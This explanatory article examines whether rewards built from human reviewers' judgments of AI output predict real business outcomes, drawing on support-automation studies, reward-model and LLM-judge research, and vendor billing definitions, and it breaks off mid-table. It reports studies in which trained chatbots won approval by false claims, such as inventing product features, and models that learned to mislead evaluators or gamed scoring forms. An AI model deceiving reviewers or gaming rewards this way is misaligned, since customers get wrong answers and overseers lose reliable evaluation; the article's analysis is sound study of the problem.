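# Checking reviewer-derived rewards against business outcomes

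## What is a reviewer-derived reward, and what would make it valid?

A reviewer-derived reward is a score based on people's judgments of an AI system's output, which a company uses to train, tune or select the system. The reviewers may be support agents, claims handlers, doctors or hired graders. They approve a draft, correct it, choose between two versions or mark it against a list of criteria. Sometimes their verdicts are the score. More often the score comes from a second model that predicts their verdicts, because people cannot read every output.

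Beyond approval, companies want outcomes such as a customer's problem solved, a claim decided correctly or an error avoided. An outcome is something that happens after someone uses the output and that somebody records independently of the reviewer's opinion. The reward is a proxy that costs less to obtain than the outcome and is available sooner. Its criterion validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which it predicts the outcome.

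### One reply, from draft to reward

Suppose a guest tells a holiday-rental company that her host has cancelled and asks when her refund will arrive. A language model drafts two replies. The support agent picks the second, corrects the refund date and sends it. A quality reviewer later marks the reply against a checklist. Within a day or two, the company has a preference, an edit, an approval and a checklist score. If anyone recorded whether the guest got her money or wrote again a week later, that record is in another database.

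The preference usually feeds a reward model, which is a model trained to predict reviewers' judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard recipe. The reward model assigns each reply a number r, and the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

When the reward model scores one reply 1 point above another, it predicts a 73% chance that a reviewer would prefer the higher-scoring reply. A gap of 3 points means a chance of about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies that reviewers chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights (its internal numbers) to make high-scoring replies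 more likely. The predicted preferences depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. We therefore can't infer anything about refunds from a reward of 4.1 alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, by how well its probabilities match real frequencies, and by the behaviour that results downstream.

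The agent's edit can supply three kinds of training feedback, which *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) calls supervision, preference and reward. For supervision, engineers train the model to reproduce the corrected text. For preference, they treat the corrected text as better than the draft. For reward, they give the draft a score, for instance one that is lower the more the agent had to change.

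The checklist, or rubric, suits an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores outputs against written criteria. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the highest possible total. Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for stating the refund date, 2 for citing the right policy and 1 for an apology, and takes off 2 for a promise the company cannot keep. A reply that states the date and apologises, but neither cites the right policy nor makes such a promise, scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. This score can serve as the reward.

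Approvals can also filter training data. The simplest way is to train only on the replies that agents approved. In rejection sampling, the model writes many replies to each message (Lambert mentions 10 to 30 or more), a reward model scores them, and only the best go into the next round of training.

Prompt optimisation rewrites a model's instructions without changing its weights. *GEPA* (2025) presents an optimiser in which a language model reads feedback on a small batch of cases and proposes a revised prompt. The feedback can include human graders' explanations of their scores. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on GEPA, points to the risk that a revision based on a small batch affects behaviour across the whole task. For example, an agent's complaint about three refund replies can change the wording of every reply the company sends.

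All of these routes produce a new policy, meaning a new version of the deployed system with its model, prompt, tools and rules, which then answers the next guest with a cancelled booking. They also share the target of quality as people judge it, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) says reward models, LLM judges and rubric scorers all approximate. The guest's later behaviour isn't included in the calculation unless someone adds it.

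### Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a chain of this sort inside Airbnb's live customer support. The system retrieves documents from the company's knowledge base and drafts two replies. While serving the customer, the agent makes four kinds of annotation:

- which reply is better, and by how much;
- whether the agent adopts the reply, and why;
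- whether the retrieved documents were relevant;
- what knowledge was missing.

Forty agents serving US customers each annotated about 11 cases a day, for a total of more than 5,000. A language model checked the annotations against what the agents wrote to customers, and human experts checked a sample. The data was then used to retrain the retrieval, ranking and reply models. Updates took weeks, compared with three months under the older process, when annotation was done offline in spreadsheets.

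Helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713, a relative gain of 8.4%. Tuning on the older offline annotations had already reached 0.691, so more than half of that gain did not depend on the new loop. People preferred the tuned model's replies in 60.12% of side-by-side comparisons and the baseline's in 33.32%. Adoption by agents rose 4.5%.

None of these figures measures a customer outcome. The helpfulness score averages the ratings of two models that imitate reviewers, one fine-tuned on human preferences and the other GPT-4 answering seven prompts about the reply. Each agrees with expert labels about 80% of the time. The paper also reports better factual correctness, as judged by agents, and citations that overlap more with the documents a human cited. Adoption comes closest to a real-world outcome, since the customer receives the reply the agent adopts, but it records the agent's decision before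 the customer reads it. The paper leaves customer satisfaction and time to resolution to future work.

The results are fair evidence that people who know the job like the new replies better. The adoption figure is weaker evidence, because the paper gives no margin of error for it and does not describe how cases or agents were assigned to the old or new model. We don't know whether guests got their problems solved more often.

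One of the paper's side experiments suggests that the choice of reviewer signal matters even before business outcomes are considered. Preference and adoption came from the same agents using the same screen, but they produced noticeably different models. Training on the clearer preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only examples in which the agent had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137.

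### Agreement is not prediction

People often merge the questions of whether reviewers agree with each other, whether the model agrees with the reviewers, and whether either one predicts the business outcome.

Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches expected by chance. If two raters match on a share P_o of cases and chance would give P_e, kappa is (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of grading answers for accuracy, human graders had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other. The language models that the study classed as human-like had kappas of 0.781 to 0.816 with the humans, so on that task they agreed with the humans about as much as the humans agreed with each other.

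Reviewers agree less on some other tasks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest was disagreement and measurement error. Much of the disagreement came from the experts' different clinical frameworks, so a model trained on such ratings has no single opinion to learn.

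Most validation stops at agreement with human judgment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers typically assess an LLM judge's validity by its alignment with human judgments. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that every main approach to evaluating dialogue is anchored in human judgment, which leaves open whether highly rated conversations produce good results. More generally, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they share a mistaken assumption or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so agreement is evidence that a measurement is repeatable, not that it is correct.

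The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A company sends 200 refund replies. Ana and Ben then review them, each approving 100 and rejecting 100, and an LLM judge does the same. The company later looks up repeat contacts, which here means guests who wrote again about the refund within seven days.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | same verdict on 196 of 200; kappa 0.96 |
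| LLM judge and Ana | same verdict on 194 of 200; kappa 0.94 |
| Ana's verdict and repeat contact | 30 of 100 approved replies, 30 of 100 rejected replies |

Ana's approval doesn't predict whether a guest will write again. Perhaps she and Ben are marking tone and policy wording, while guests write again because their refunds are stuck in a payment queue. A judge that closely copies a reviewer can't predict an outcome much better than the reviewer does, and this judge differs from Ana on only six replies. Even if all six differences favoured it, 27 guests who received replies it approved would have written again, compared with 33 who received replies it rejected.

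### Measuring prediction

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how closely two quantities move together. It runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, we multiply how far each case's score is above or below the average score by how far its outcome is above or below the average outcome. We then add up these products and scale the sum by the spread of both quantities. The points lie on a rising straight line when r is 1 and on a falling one when r is −1. When r is 0, there is no straight-line relation, as with Ana's approvals. Spearman's ρ (rho), a common variant, uses ranks instead of raw values.

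Chen and colleagues had an LLM judge score 60 sales conversations between human consultants and customers at a Chinese matchmaking platform. The score for how fully the consultant drew out the customer's needs correlated with whether the customer paid (ρ = 0.368). Conversations with higher scores ended in payment more often, but there were many exceptions.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation above 0.90 between their human and automated checkers, calculated from eight averages, one for each of four annotation steps under each of two timings. Because the paired items are averages, the correlation shows that both kinds of checker find the same steps troublesome, but not that they flag the same annotations.

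The correlation also comes from a sample of only 60 conversations, and another 60 would give a somewhat different value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For ρ = 0.368 and 60 cases, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.57, which runs from a weak correlation to a fairly strong one. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many cases.

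The cases also have to be reasonably independent. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 ± 0.05 between an LLM judge and human experts on 892 rubric checks. The interval comes from resampling the 135 submissions that were checked rather than the individual checks, which is right if checks on the same submission resemble each other. Similarly, 5,000 support cases from 40 Airbnb agents provide less information than 5,000 unrelated cases, because each agent's habits affect a hundred or more of them.

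Even a precise correlation does not show that changing the policy would change the outcome. To test that, a company can run a randomised test (an A/B test), which assigns each customer or case to a policy at random. Each group then gets about the same mix of patient and impatient guests, and of easy and hard refunds, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is evidence that the policy caused it. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) analyses an Airbnb experiment of this design, which ran from 2014 to 2016. Airbnb randomly selected the listings whose guests would be offered a $25 coupon for leaving a review, and the two groups of listings were similar on characteristics recorded beforehand.

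Suppose the rental company sends 2,000 refund cases to the old policy and 2,000 to the new one, and the repeat contact rate is 30% under the old policy and 27% under the new one. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, so the new policy probably helps, but the improvement may be very small. With 500 cases in each group, the interval for the same three-point difference would run from −2.6 to 8.6, and the company could not rule out that the new policy makes things worse.

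Airbnb has run tests with a support outcome elsewhere in its business. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025) describes an A/B experiment that varied how much weight the search ranking gave to the predicted chance that a booking would lead to a support request. The team counted both total bookings and bookings that needed support. Heavier weights reduced both, so counting only support requests would have missed the drop in bookings. The team chose a weight that cut support needs without hurting the booking rate. A comparable test of Agent-in-the-Loop would randomly assign incoming cases to the old and new models and count how many guests in each group had to write again.

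## Why might reviewers approve outputs that turn out badly?

In the refund example, Ana and Ben nearly always agreed, yet Ana's approval did not predict whether a guest would write again. Reviewers approve bad outputs for several reasons, and whether collecting more approvals will help depends on the reason.

Suppose reviewers compare a reply that promises a refund in three days with one that correctly gives ten. If they know the right answer but make random mistakes, picking the correct reply only 80% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices still scores that reply about 1.4 points higher. The mistakes narrow the gap in scores but don't change which reply ranks higher. Collecting more comparisons also reduces the margin of error on the 80% figure, from about 8 percentage points with 100 comparisons to under 1 with 10,000.

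If reviewers like the confident three-day promise and pick it 60% of the time, the reward model scores that wrong reply about 0.4 points higher than the right one. Another 10,000 comparisons would average out the reviewers' random slips (noise) but not the leaning they share (bias), so they would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The next policy is trained on that bias and will promise three-day refunds more often.

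### Facts the reviewer cannot see

A reviewer who approves a refund reply usually can't see the payment queue, so they have to guess whether the refund will be delayed. If delays are unrelated to how the reply is worded, this missing information adds noise, which makes approval a weaker predictor of the outcome but doesn't favour any particular wording. It adds bias if the reply can influence the reviewer's guess, because a more optimistic reply is then more likely to be approved.

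In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop to test this. A chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper could learn about them only by asking it. A larger language model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations, and the team trained the chatbot on those choices. They also calculated what each purchase was worth. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable item scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

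When the simulated shopper judged conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. The team trained a second chatbot on judgments the simulated shopper made after seeing some of the purchase's simulated consequences, then tried both chatbots on 200 people.

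| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the item was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would see no difference between the chatbots. The experiment used ten invented shopping scenarios with pre-written chatbot answers, and the training judgments came from a language model. The experiment is good evidence that hidden facts can produce this bias, but we can't use it to estimate how large the bias is in live customer support.

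### Answers to a different question

Reviewers score the items on a form, which may not cover what the company wants to know. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the form that quality staff at T-Tech use to score support chats for a bank. Evaluators record whether the agent resolved the issue and deduct points for misinformation, but they also deduct points for a missing greeting, filler words, dry template phrases and failing to present the company's "unified customer proposition". A correct chat can therefore lose points for being curt, while a polite chat with a small factual error keeps those points.

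Because every reviewer uses the same form, the points it gives for greetings bias all their scores in the same way. Twelve trained evaluators at T-Tech agreed well on the total score, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) of about 0.8. Averaging their scores would remove some individual errors but wouldn't change the weight on greetings. A model trained on the total can gain points by greeting every customer, even if it gets no better at solving problems.

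### Personal habit and T-Tech's copilot

Reviewers also have their own working habits, which matter a good deal at T-Tech because operators' decisions to accept or correct a suggestion help determine what the AI system may do unsupervised.

Borovkov and colleagues introduced the system in stages. They first recorded operators' screens, chats and clicks, and trained a language model to predict the next action. The model then worked as a copilot, proposing actions while an operator watched. Minor steps could run automatically, but the operator had to accept or correct critical actions, such as sending a message or closing a chat.

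Each of those decisions became a training label for a critic, a second model that predicts whether an operator would accept a proposed action. The critic scores the action from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system carries out the action; otherwise, an operator takes over. The team sets the threshold so that operators would have accepted a target share, such as 90%, of the critical actions that pass. At first, an operator still checks the step that ends each session. Because the critic is trained to predict acceptance, it will tend to pass any kind of error that operators routinely accept.

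In copilot mode, operators accepted 86.73% of proposed clicks, 84.81% of proposed chat closures and 91.7% of proposed transfers, but only 50.81% of proposed messages. To find out why operators rejected proposals, the team took 9,370 rejected actions from four days and sorted them into seven groups by what the model had proposed and what the operator did instead. Annotators read 100 cases from each group, and the team extrapolated the results to all 9,370.

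| Reason for rejection | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 43.2% |
| The action was acceptable, but the operator preferred another or took an optional step | 37.2% |
| Other | 12.7% |
| The model lacked information or tools, such as a customer's image or a phone call | 6.9% |

The operators behind the 37.2% softened a sentence, added an emoji or made a check the procedure did not require. If operators have different tastes but handle similar mixes of cases, much of this will average out as noise. A taste that most of them share introduces bias, and the critic learns to hold back acceptable actions that go against it.

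Borovkov and colleagues also trained the model to prefer each operator's correction to its own rejected proposal. Its accuracy at predicting actions fell from 76.03% to 69.97% with one method and to 68.73% with another. They suspect that many of the pairs reflected operators' style or caution rather than correctness. They also think the model could score well by favouring whichever type of action operators often substituted, without learning when that action was right. Accuracy may also have fallen because rejected cases are harder than ordinary ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of habit.

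The shares in the table are approximate because annotators read only about 700 cases. They read only rejections, so we don't know how often operators accepted a wrong action, which is the more dangerous mistake when acceptance is used to train the critic.

The randomised tests give strong evidence that the system saves labour. In the main test, with about 15,500 customers in each group over seven days, operators' active time per customer fell from 227 seconds under the human-only process to 139 seconds, a drop of 39% (95% interval: 35% to 42%). The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. The time saving was 16% against an older scripted chatbot. In a third test, removing the operator's final confirmation cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds. The paper reports this as a 25% reduction, although the two averages imply 20%.

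The evidence about customers is weaker. "Resolution correctness" did not differ significantly between the groups, but this measure is itself a blind rating, which staff give on the form that also covers greetings and filler words. The count of automated sessions can also include failures. If a customer stops replying, the session counts as automated after a timeout, and any later message opens a new session, so a customer who gives up and comes back can appear as a success followed by a new case. T-Tech does monitor returning customers and satisfaction as warning signs, and its later study, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), reports repeat contact alongside errors found by experts.

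### A suggestion already on the screen

A reviewer who starts with a finished draft can approve it without working out their own answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

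In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as the work of an AI system, but had written them themselves and planted the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

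Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and approved more errors. The effect was small, and overall accuracy did not fall, because these workers also rejected fewer correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for a valid figure. Similarly, a support agent may notice a mistyped refund date but miss that the draft applies the wrong cancellation policy.

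*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists relied more on AI output when they were short of time, including when it was wrong, although AI help still improved their performance overall. They were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the draft may therefore reduce automation bias, but it may also make them more likely to reject a correct draft that contradicts their answer.

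Reviewers don't always accept AI output by default, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Doctors have often declined AI help. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Experienced support agents probably fall between these doctors and Beck's online workers, depending on how many chats they have open.

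Reviewers who accept whatever is on the screen introduce bias rather than the noise of a momentary lapse of attention, because the errors that survive are the model's own. Earlier research that Beck and colleagues cite found that annotators' errors are more systematic when they start from pre-filled suggestions than when they work from scratch. Agreement between reviewers can then overstate quality, since they have all seen the same suggestion. If a model misreads the same cancellation policy in 500 drafts and agents approve 200 of them, the next round of training will include 200 approved examples of the misreading.

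### Wording that hides an error

Reviewers may also miss an error because the output contains a convincing argument for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model method described earlier.) They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They scored the answers with reward models based on human judgments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

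The team then asked 35 people to judge the model's answers and 10 students to judge its programs, using outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with a reward model built for the task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

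Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models' answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the team rewarded correctness directly, more outputs were correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

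*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later examined the code and found serious problems in the question task. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score how an argument sounded but not whether the answer was right. The model being trained received so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from that text.

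Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three setups with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages therefore explain much of the gain in accuracy, while the original decline may have depended partly on the older model. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or re-run the other two setups.

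*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said they had withheld the passage on purpose because real reviewers have no time to check long documents, and that many companies also have to cut long inputs.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on approval makes models misleading, but it also identifies a real danger when the reward model scores answers without the passage. A reward model that scores refund replies without the payment record has much the same problem, because it can reward a plausible date but can't check whether the date is true. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback from users, rather than hired annotators, has produced misleading behaviour in deployed products.

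Newer models can persuade people of false answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz takers towards wrong answers, although most quiz takers resisted. The model had been told to persuade, so the result doesn't show whether training on approvals would produce the same behavior. Where persuasive wording does win approval for errors, it is the most troublesome kind of bias, because training changes wording and optimizing harder for the reward is likely to produce more of it.

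### Harms that outcome records miss

When a reviewer's verdict and the outcome disagree, the reviewer may be right. Suppose someone impersonates a customer and an agent changes the account's phone number without verifying their identity. The agent settles the request quickly, nobody writes again, and the impostor may leave a top satisfaction rating. A guest who is wrongly told that no refund is due may also believe it and never write again. Both cases would count as successes if measured by repeat contact.

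A reviewer can catch such cases by reading the chat. T-Tech's form has entries for a failed identity check, for misinformation with critical consequences and for an action the customer did not request. In clinical work, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to research cited in *For the record*, a review of AI-assisted clinical notes. Omissions were harder to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

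These harms are a good reason to keep reviewers, but they don't justify trusting a single accept-or-reject button, which records a skipped identity check the same way as a dislike of emojis. Borovkov and colleagues propose labeling outputs as acceptable as is, acceptable with minor edits, incorrect, missing verification, or wrong workflow. A company could then block every action that lacks verification without also training the critic to block replies just because an operator would have phrased them more gently.

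## What counts as a good outcome, and who records it?

Before a company can check reviewers' scores against outcomes, it has to decide what a good outcome is, and reasonable definitions can give very different numbers.

Suppose the holiday-rental company's AI agent handles 1,000 conversations. It passes 200 of them to a person. Another 500 end with the customer confirming that the problem is solved, and 300 end in silence. Within a week, 40 of the customers who confirmed and 90 of the silent ones come back about the same problem.

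The resolution rate for the same service depends on how a resolution is defined. If it is any conversation that didn't go to a person, the rate is 80%. If the customer also has to stay away for a week, the 130 customers who came back in that time no longer count, and the rate is 67%. If the customer has to confirm the solution, the rate is 50%.

Confirmation is better evidence than silence here, since 8% of the customers who confirmed came back, compared with 30% of the silent ones. But 210 silent customers never came back, and the 50% figure counts them all as failures.

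### Four measures for customer support

The support platform logs escalations (transfers to a person) automatically, so "no escalation" is the easiest outcome to collect, but it misses customers who give up. *Analyze customer agent's performance*, a help page from the sales and support software company HubSpot, calls conversations without human involvement "deflections" and warns that some of these customers may have left because the AI couldn't answer.

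A company can also raise its no-escalation rate by making it harder to reach a person. Suppose the rental company hides its "talk to a person" button in a menu. Of the next 1,000 conversations, 100 go to a person, 450 end in confirmation and 450 end in silence. Of the 900 customers who don't reach a person, 240 come back within a week. The no-escalation rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the confirmation rate falls to 45%. The share of conversations with neither an escalation nor a return within a week is 66%, slightly worse than before.

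The platform decides which customer responses count as confirmation. In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher explains that Intercom accepts a reply such as "Ok thanks" as confirmation for its AI agent, Fin. Polite customers may write that before they know whether the answer works. A company can collect more confirmations by asking early or by counting a click as confirmation. One user of Zendesk, another support platform, complained that customers unknowingly closed their tickets by marking an article as useful, then left negative feedback.

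To measure repeat contact, a company has to recognise the same customer and the same problem, often across chat, email and phone. The measure misses customers who solve the problem elsewhere or stop trying. The company can also lower the count by shortening the period or defining "the same problem" narrowly. Zendesk's rules before May 2026, described in its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, treated one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. A guest who asked again on another device could therefore count as a success followed by a new case, as at T-Tech.

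Satisfaction surveys record customers' opinions, but only from those who answer. They also mix the quality of the help with feelings about the result, so a customer may give one star to a correct answer that denies them a refund. Staff can raise the average by sending surveys only after friendly conversations. On its own help site, Salesforce separately tracks satisfaction, conversations that end without a handoff, and solutions that customers confirm. This is sensible because a combined score would hide a rise in one measure that came at the expense of another.

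### How vendors define a billable resolution

Several vendors now use outcome-based pricing, charging for each result instead of each user or message. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* points out that the vendors still decide what counts as an outcome.

HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* gives the company's definition as of August 2026, and Zendesk has published the rules it introduced in May 2026. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* quotes Salesforce's formal definition from Prasad Raje, a senior vice president there. Pegasystems, which makes software for running business processes, charges per completed "case", which it describes as a task executed from start to finish.

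| Vendor | When it charges for a resolution | If the customer leaves in silence |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot | The AI shared a source or performed an action, and the customer did not ask for a person within 72 hours of their last message | Charges |
| Intercom | The customer confirms the answer, or leaves without asking for more help | Charges |
| Salesforce | The conversation had at least two turns and the last feedback was not negative; in addition, either the customer did not escalate or the last feedback was positive | Charges |
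| Zendesk | The customer does not follow up for 72 hours, and a language model then judges from the text that the AI resolved the request | Charges if the model approves |
| Pegasystems | The task is complete | Depends on the task |

Salesforce excludes abandoned conversations but defines them narrowly, as those with fewer than two turns. If a customer sends a few messages and then stops replying, Salesforce counts a resolution and charges $2 after two hours in messaging or ten minutes on a voice call. In its launch announcement, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under the formal definition the customer has to give negative feedback or ask for a person to avoid the charge. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why customers leave or what they do next.

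Intercom also charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. When Fin runs on another company's support software, Fin's rules treat 24 hours of silence after its last answer as a resolution. A refund that takes ten days would arrive after all of these waiting periods had ended.

The vendors also differ in how they treat returning customers. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Suppose all 130 returning customers in the 1,000-conversation example reopen their original chats and Fin still can't help them. At 99 cents per resolution, Intercom would charge $663.30 for 670 conversations. If those customers phoned instead, it would charge $792.

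HubSpot fixes its verdict after 72 hours, and later negative feedback or transfer requests don't change it. If a customer replies to an email thread after that, the conversation reopens and can produce a second charge. HubSpot presents this as payment for separate issues, but it doesn't describe any check that the second issue is new.

Zendesk uses one definition of a resolution for billing and another for its reported resolution rate. It charges only for "verified" resolutions, which its evaluation model has approved. Conversations that the model doesn't approve count as "contained" and are free. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the reported rate used to include only verified conversations but now includes contained ones too. Suppose the 130 customers in the example all return after the 72 hours, and the model approves 720 of the 800 conversations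 that didn't go to a person. The reported rate would be 72% under the old formula and 80% under the new one. Zendesk is also recalculating up to two years of past results, so an old report may no longer match the dashboard.

Vendors define success too differently for their success rates to show whose product is better. HubSpot claims that its AI resolves 65% of conversations, and Salesforce claims 70% on its own help site. The gap could come from the definitions or the customers' questions as easily as from the AI.

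In sales, a billable outcome can be the AI's own classification. Intercom charges $9.99 when its AI agent, Fin, classifies a prospect as meeting the client's criteria and passes the prospect on, but only $0.99 when Fin rules the prospect out. The higher charge doesn't require a sale, so a company that wants to know whether its AI finds good prospects would have to check which of them later bought something.

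Mansfield, whose firm helps companies negotiate software contracts, advises buyers to put the definition, billing checks and a way to settle disputes in the order form. His firm profits from this work, but the advice is sound. Buyers should also obtain the verdict on each conversation, because they can't compare a monthly total with refunds or reviewers' scores case by case.

### An LLM judge is another proxy

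Zendesk and Atlassian both use a language model to certify resolutions. Zendesk says a dedicated AI model has "independently confirmed" each resolution it charges for. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer with no handoff, plus a verdict of "resolved" from the system's own LLM judge.

A judge can improve on treating a customer's silence as success, because it can tell from the text when a reply doesn't answer the question. Zendesk gives the example of a customer who asks about the status of a refund and is told only that refunds take five to seven business days. Zendesk uses the example to criticise its rivals, but the point is fair.

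Suppose the AI writes, "We issued your refund on Monday," and the guest thanks it. The transcript would be the same whether or not the payment went through, so even a very capable judge needs other information to tell which happened. The judge's verdict is a prediction of the outcome and therefore a proxy, like Ana's approval.

Validating Ana's approvals against the judge's verdicts is therefore circular. Both depend on how the reply reads, so they can agree while both are wrong about the refund. If the company tuned the judge on reviewers' labels, it trained the judge to agree with reviewers. If it used the judge to choose between policies, the chosen policy's high pass rate partly reflects that selection. Even a judge from another company can repeat the AI's mistake if both rely on the same out-of-date cancellation policy.

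The company can test the judge by checking which customers contact it again. Suppose the judge passes 243 of the 300 silent conversations and fails 57. If customers come back after 54 of the passed conversations and 36 of the failed ones, the return rates are 22% and 63%, so the judge's verdicts help predict repeat contact.

*Zendesk Relate 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Zendesk's new evaluator will also track what the customer does next. That would add evidence from outside the transcript, although Zendesk's help page describes only a check of the conversation's text. Info-Tech Research Group thinks the claim that resolutions are verified can't be confirmed without something like Quality Score, Zendesk's automatic scoring of every conversation. But Quality Score also grades conversations, so it too would need to be checked against evidence from outside them.

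### What a system of record adds

A system of record is the database a business relies on for a particular fact, such as a payment ledger for refunds or a booking system for reservations. The ledger shows whether the company paid the guest, how much, when and to which account. The finance team keeps it to balance the accounts, and a more reassuring reply can't change its entries. Two conversations can have identical transcripts but different payment records, and the judge doesn't have those records.

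The company can use the booking record only if it stores the booking number with each conversation. It also has to choose the right field. If the AI marked a support ticket "solved", that field records only the AI's own claim. A completed case at Pegasystems is stronger evidence when completion requires a payment or change of address, though the AI may have changed the wrong address. The company can test a field by asking whether the entry would be different if the customer's problem remained.

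A payment record doesn't show whether the guest was entitled to the money, so reviewers or auditors still have to check whether the action was right.

### When silence is good enough

In TechTarget's *Salesforce productizes its own customer service AI agent for users*, Raje says that when a case doesn't need to be escalated, that is "a clear signal that the agent has done the job." This is often reasonable for simple, frequent requests.

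After a password reset, for example, a customer whose new password works has no reason to write back, but one who is still locked out finds out within minutes and has a strong reason to return. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 resets a month and only 1,500 customers confirm success. Counting only confirmations would miss most of the successes. The company could check a random sample of 400 silent customers against its login records. If 388 had logged in within an hour, it could estimate that about 97% of silent customers got back in, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

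The company could then count silence as success for password resets and repeat the check periodically, especially after changing the AI or making human help harder to reach. It couldn't assume that the 97% figure also applies to refunds. A guest may stay silent for ten days because she is waiting for money that will never arrive, or permanently because she believes a wrong answer.

### Claims, renewals and errors

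Claims departments and subscription businesses usually keep better records of outcomes than anyone could collect from a chat window, but many of those records exist only because someone chose to appeal, cancel or complain.

| Outcome | Who records it | What it misses | How a company or its staff could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
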